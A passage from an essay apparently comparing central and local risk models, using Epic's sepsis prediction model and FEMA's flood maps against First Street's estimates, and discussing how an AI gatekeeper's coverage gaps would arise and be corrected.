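Hospitals also have to decide what counts as sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, and applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 encounters. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition used for training, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores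 from before a clinician ordered a lactic acid test, a common sign that the clinician suspects sepsis. (In the four-system study, the corresponding falls were at most 0.02.)

The second version has not replaced the first everywhere. Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. A central maintainer can correct a model once for all its users, but only those who install the new version benefit.

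### The official flood map and its rivals

In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) draws the official flood maps. They mark zones where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year, or about 26% over a 30-year mortgage. Lenders generally have to require flood insurance for mortgaged buildings inside these zones, while owners outside them can choose whether to buy it.

First Street, a company that models climate risk, finds many more properties in danger than FEMA's official zones include. Its first national model identified 14.6 million properties with the level of risk that defines those zones, compared with FEMA's 8.7 million, according to Climate Impact Lab. By 2023 First Street's count had risen to 17.7 million, more than twice the number in FEMA's zones (Carrier Management, 2023). CRE Daily's *Flood Maps Fail Millions in High Risk Urban Areas*, citing the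 Wall Street Journal, gives the latest figures as about 8 million homes inside the official zones and another 13 million properties at the same risk outside them.

Much of the difference comes from what the models include. First Street uses current climate data and calculates the depth of flooding from rain as well as from rivers and the sea. FEMA's maps have long neglected rainfall, according to MPR News' *New data reveals FEMA missed major flood risks at Camp Mystic* (2025), an account of the Texas flood that killed more than two dozen people at a summer camp. First Street's maps put at least 17 of the camp's structures in the path of the water, more than FEMA's did. But a correct prediction protects people only if someone acts on it, and FEMA had also marked an area containing at least four cabins for young campers as an extreme hazard.

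### How appeals change the map

When FEMA publishes a preliminary map, residents and communities have 90 days to appeal or comment, according to the agency's *Community Members' Guide to Initiating Map Revisions*. An owner might submit a survey showing that a house stands on a rise too small for the official model to include. Hayek thought a central authority would miss this kind of local fact.

Lea and Pralle (2021), in *To Appeal and Amend*, compared preliminary and current versions of recently updated flood maps and found that the revisions had removed a net of more than 20,000 buildings from the flood zones. Zones changed more often where homes were newer and more valuable and where a larger share of residents were white. They infer that changes are more common where people have more money. Their totals don't show how many of the removals were correct.

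Even if every successful appeal is correct, appeals can make the map less cautious. Suppose a preliminary map wrongly puts 100 safe homes inside the zone and wrongly leaves 100 endangered homes outside it. The owners of 60 of the safe homes appeal to avoid paying for insurance, and they win. Nobody appeals to have an endangered home added. The map now has 140 errors instead of 200, but it shows 60 too few endangered homes, while the original map had the right total because its errors cancelled out.

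An AI gatekeeper would have the same problem if only the companies whose actions it blocked had a reason to correct its model. Those companies would report predictions of harm that were too high but not those that were too low. The maintainer would have to search for missing dangers, perhaps by paying people to report them or by checking a random sample of approved actions.

### Doubts about the independent models

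First Street's figures are also uncertain. In Katie Couric Media's *FEMA's Flood Maps Often Miss Dangerous Flash Flood Risks, Leaving Homeowners Unprepared*, a First Street researcher blames errors in the official maps partly on political influence over updates. But First Street sells risk data, so it has an interest in how its figures compare with the official maps.

*Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026) found that First Street's estimates of flood damage across the United States were roughly twice as high as other models'. Three models that FEMA uses to price federal flood insurance came much closer to past claims. On average, they predicted annual losses of $1.80 per $1,000 of cover, compared with $1.74 in claims since 1978, adjusted for inflation and growth in the number of insured homes.

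That close match depends on the period. Claims since 2000 averaged $2.37, about a third more than the models predicted. The record also comes mainly from places the official maps already treat as dangerous. Official zones contain about 4% of American properties but 57% of residential flood policies. Insurance claims are therefore a weaker test of First Street's predictions for the millions of homes it adds outside the zones.

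Other comparisons show how far models can disagree. In Florida, the one state that regulates flood models, Karen Clark & Company's estimates were about 13 times lower than those of other models. In Los Angeles, researchers compared First Street's data with PRIMo-Drain, a model that represents the city's drainage in detail. According to Dusseau and colleagues, the two agreed on which properties were at risk only about one time in four. For smaller local government areas, *Comparing first street foundation and PRIMo flood hazard data* reports that the two models' estimates of exposed people and property differed by a factor of 4 to 18.

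First Street is therefore better described as a rival central model than as local knowledge. It covers the whole country and can show dangers that FEMA's maps omit, but a local model that includes the drains may give a different result for a particular street. If the results differ, a gatekeeper should investigate the street before approving an action that depends on it staying dry.

### Which coverage gaps each arrangement leaves

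The gaps in the sepsis model and the flood maps have different causes, and moving from a central model to federated ones closes some gaps but creates others.

| Cause of the gap | Central model | Separate local models | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer lacks a local fact | Common, especially where nobody knows whom to ask | Less common, if each party models its own domain well | Less common, if the owners include the fact |
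| An effect crosses a boundary that nobody is responsible for | Less common, if the model covers both sides | Common, because each party's model stops at its own boundary | Less common, if someone models the connection |
| A party cannot afford a model | The maintainer can supply a basic model, but may correct it less often for poorer parties | The party's whole domain may have no model | The party's part may be missing |

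A central maintainer can fill gaps in its local knowledge by letting parties correct its model or by requesting facts when it needs them. In FedWorld's tests, sharing other clients' experience improved predictions where a client's own knowledge had gaps. None of these methods will find a fact that no one has noticed. For example, if staff at every hospital have stopped noticing the same alarm, combining their records won't reveal the danger.

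Someone needs to maintain a model of the connections to cover the gaps at boundaries. In the flood example, this could be a river authority that adds up the extra water from all fifty paved fields. A federation of builders could agree to create one, but the people most at risk live in the town, so the town would need a say in what the authority models.

Poverty causes gaps under both arrangements. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports survey results from American hospitals. In 2024, 86% of those in larger hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Larger hospitals and those in systems were also more likely to report testing models locally for accuracy and bias. The survey does not prove that money caused these differences. Small hospitals also lack data.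 Mass General Brigham trained the second version of Epic's model on about 250,000 encounters from five months. A hospital with 5,000 encounters a year would need 50 years to collect as many, although fewer might be enough for useful training.

The flood maps show that a central model does not remove this inequality. Wealthier neighbourhoods get more changes to the official map, but a poorer family can be ruined if an error leaves its endangered home outside the flood zone. *Flood risk and the US mortgage market*, a report by the US consumer finance regulator (CFPB), found that borrowers in inland areas at risk of flooding had lower incomes and made smaller down payments than borrowers elsewhere. These borrowers may lack enough insurance, and they are also the least able to pay for repairs.

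A public body could provide a basic model for parties that have none and pay for local testing. Until it has tested the model locally, it should allow wide margins for error, which means the gatekeeper will refuse more of those parties' harmless actions. A small clinic might then be unable to use an AI system that a large hospital uses every day, so the testing budget has to cover places where few patients will benefit.
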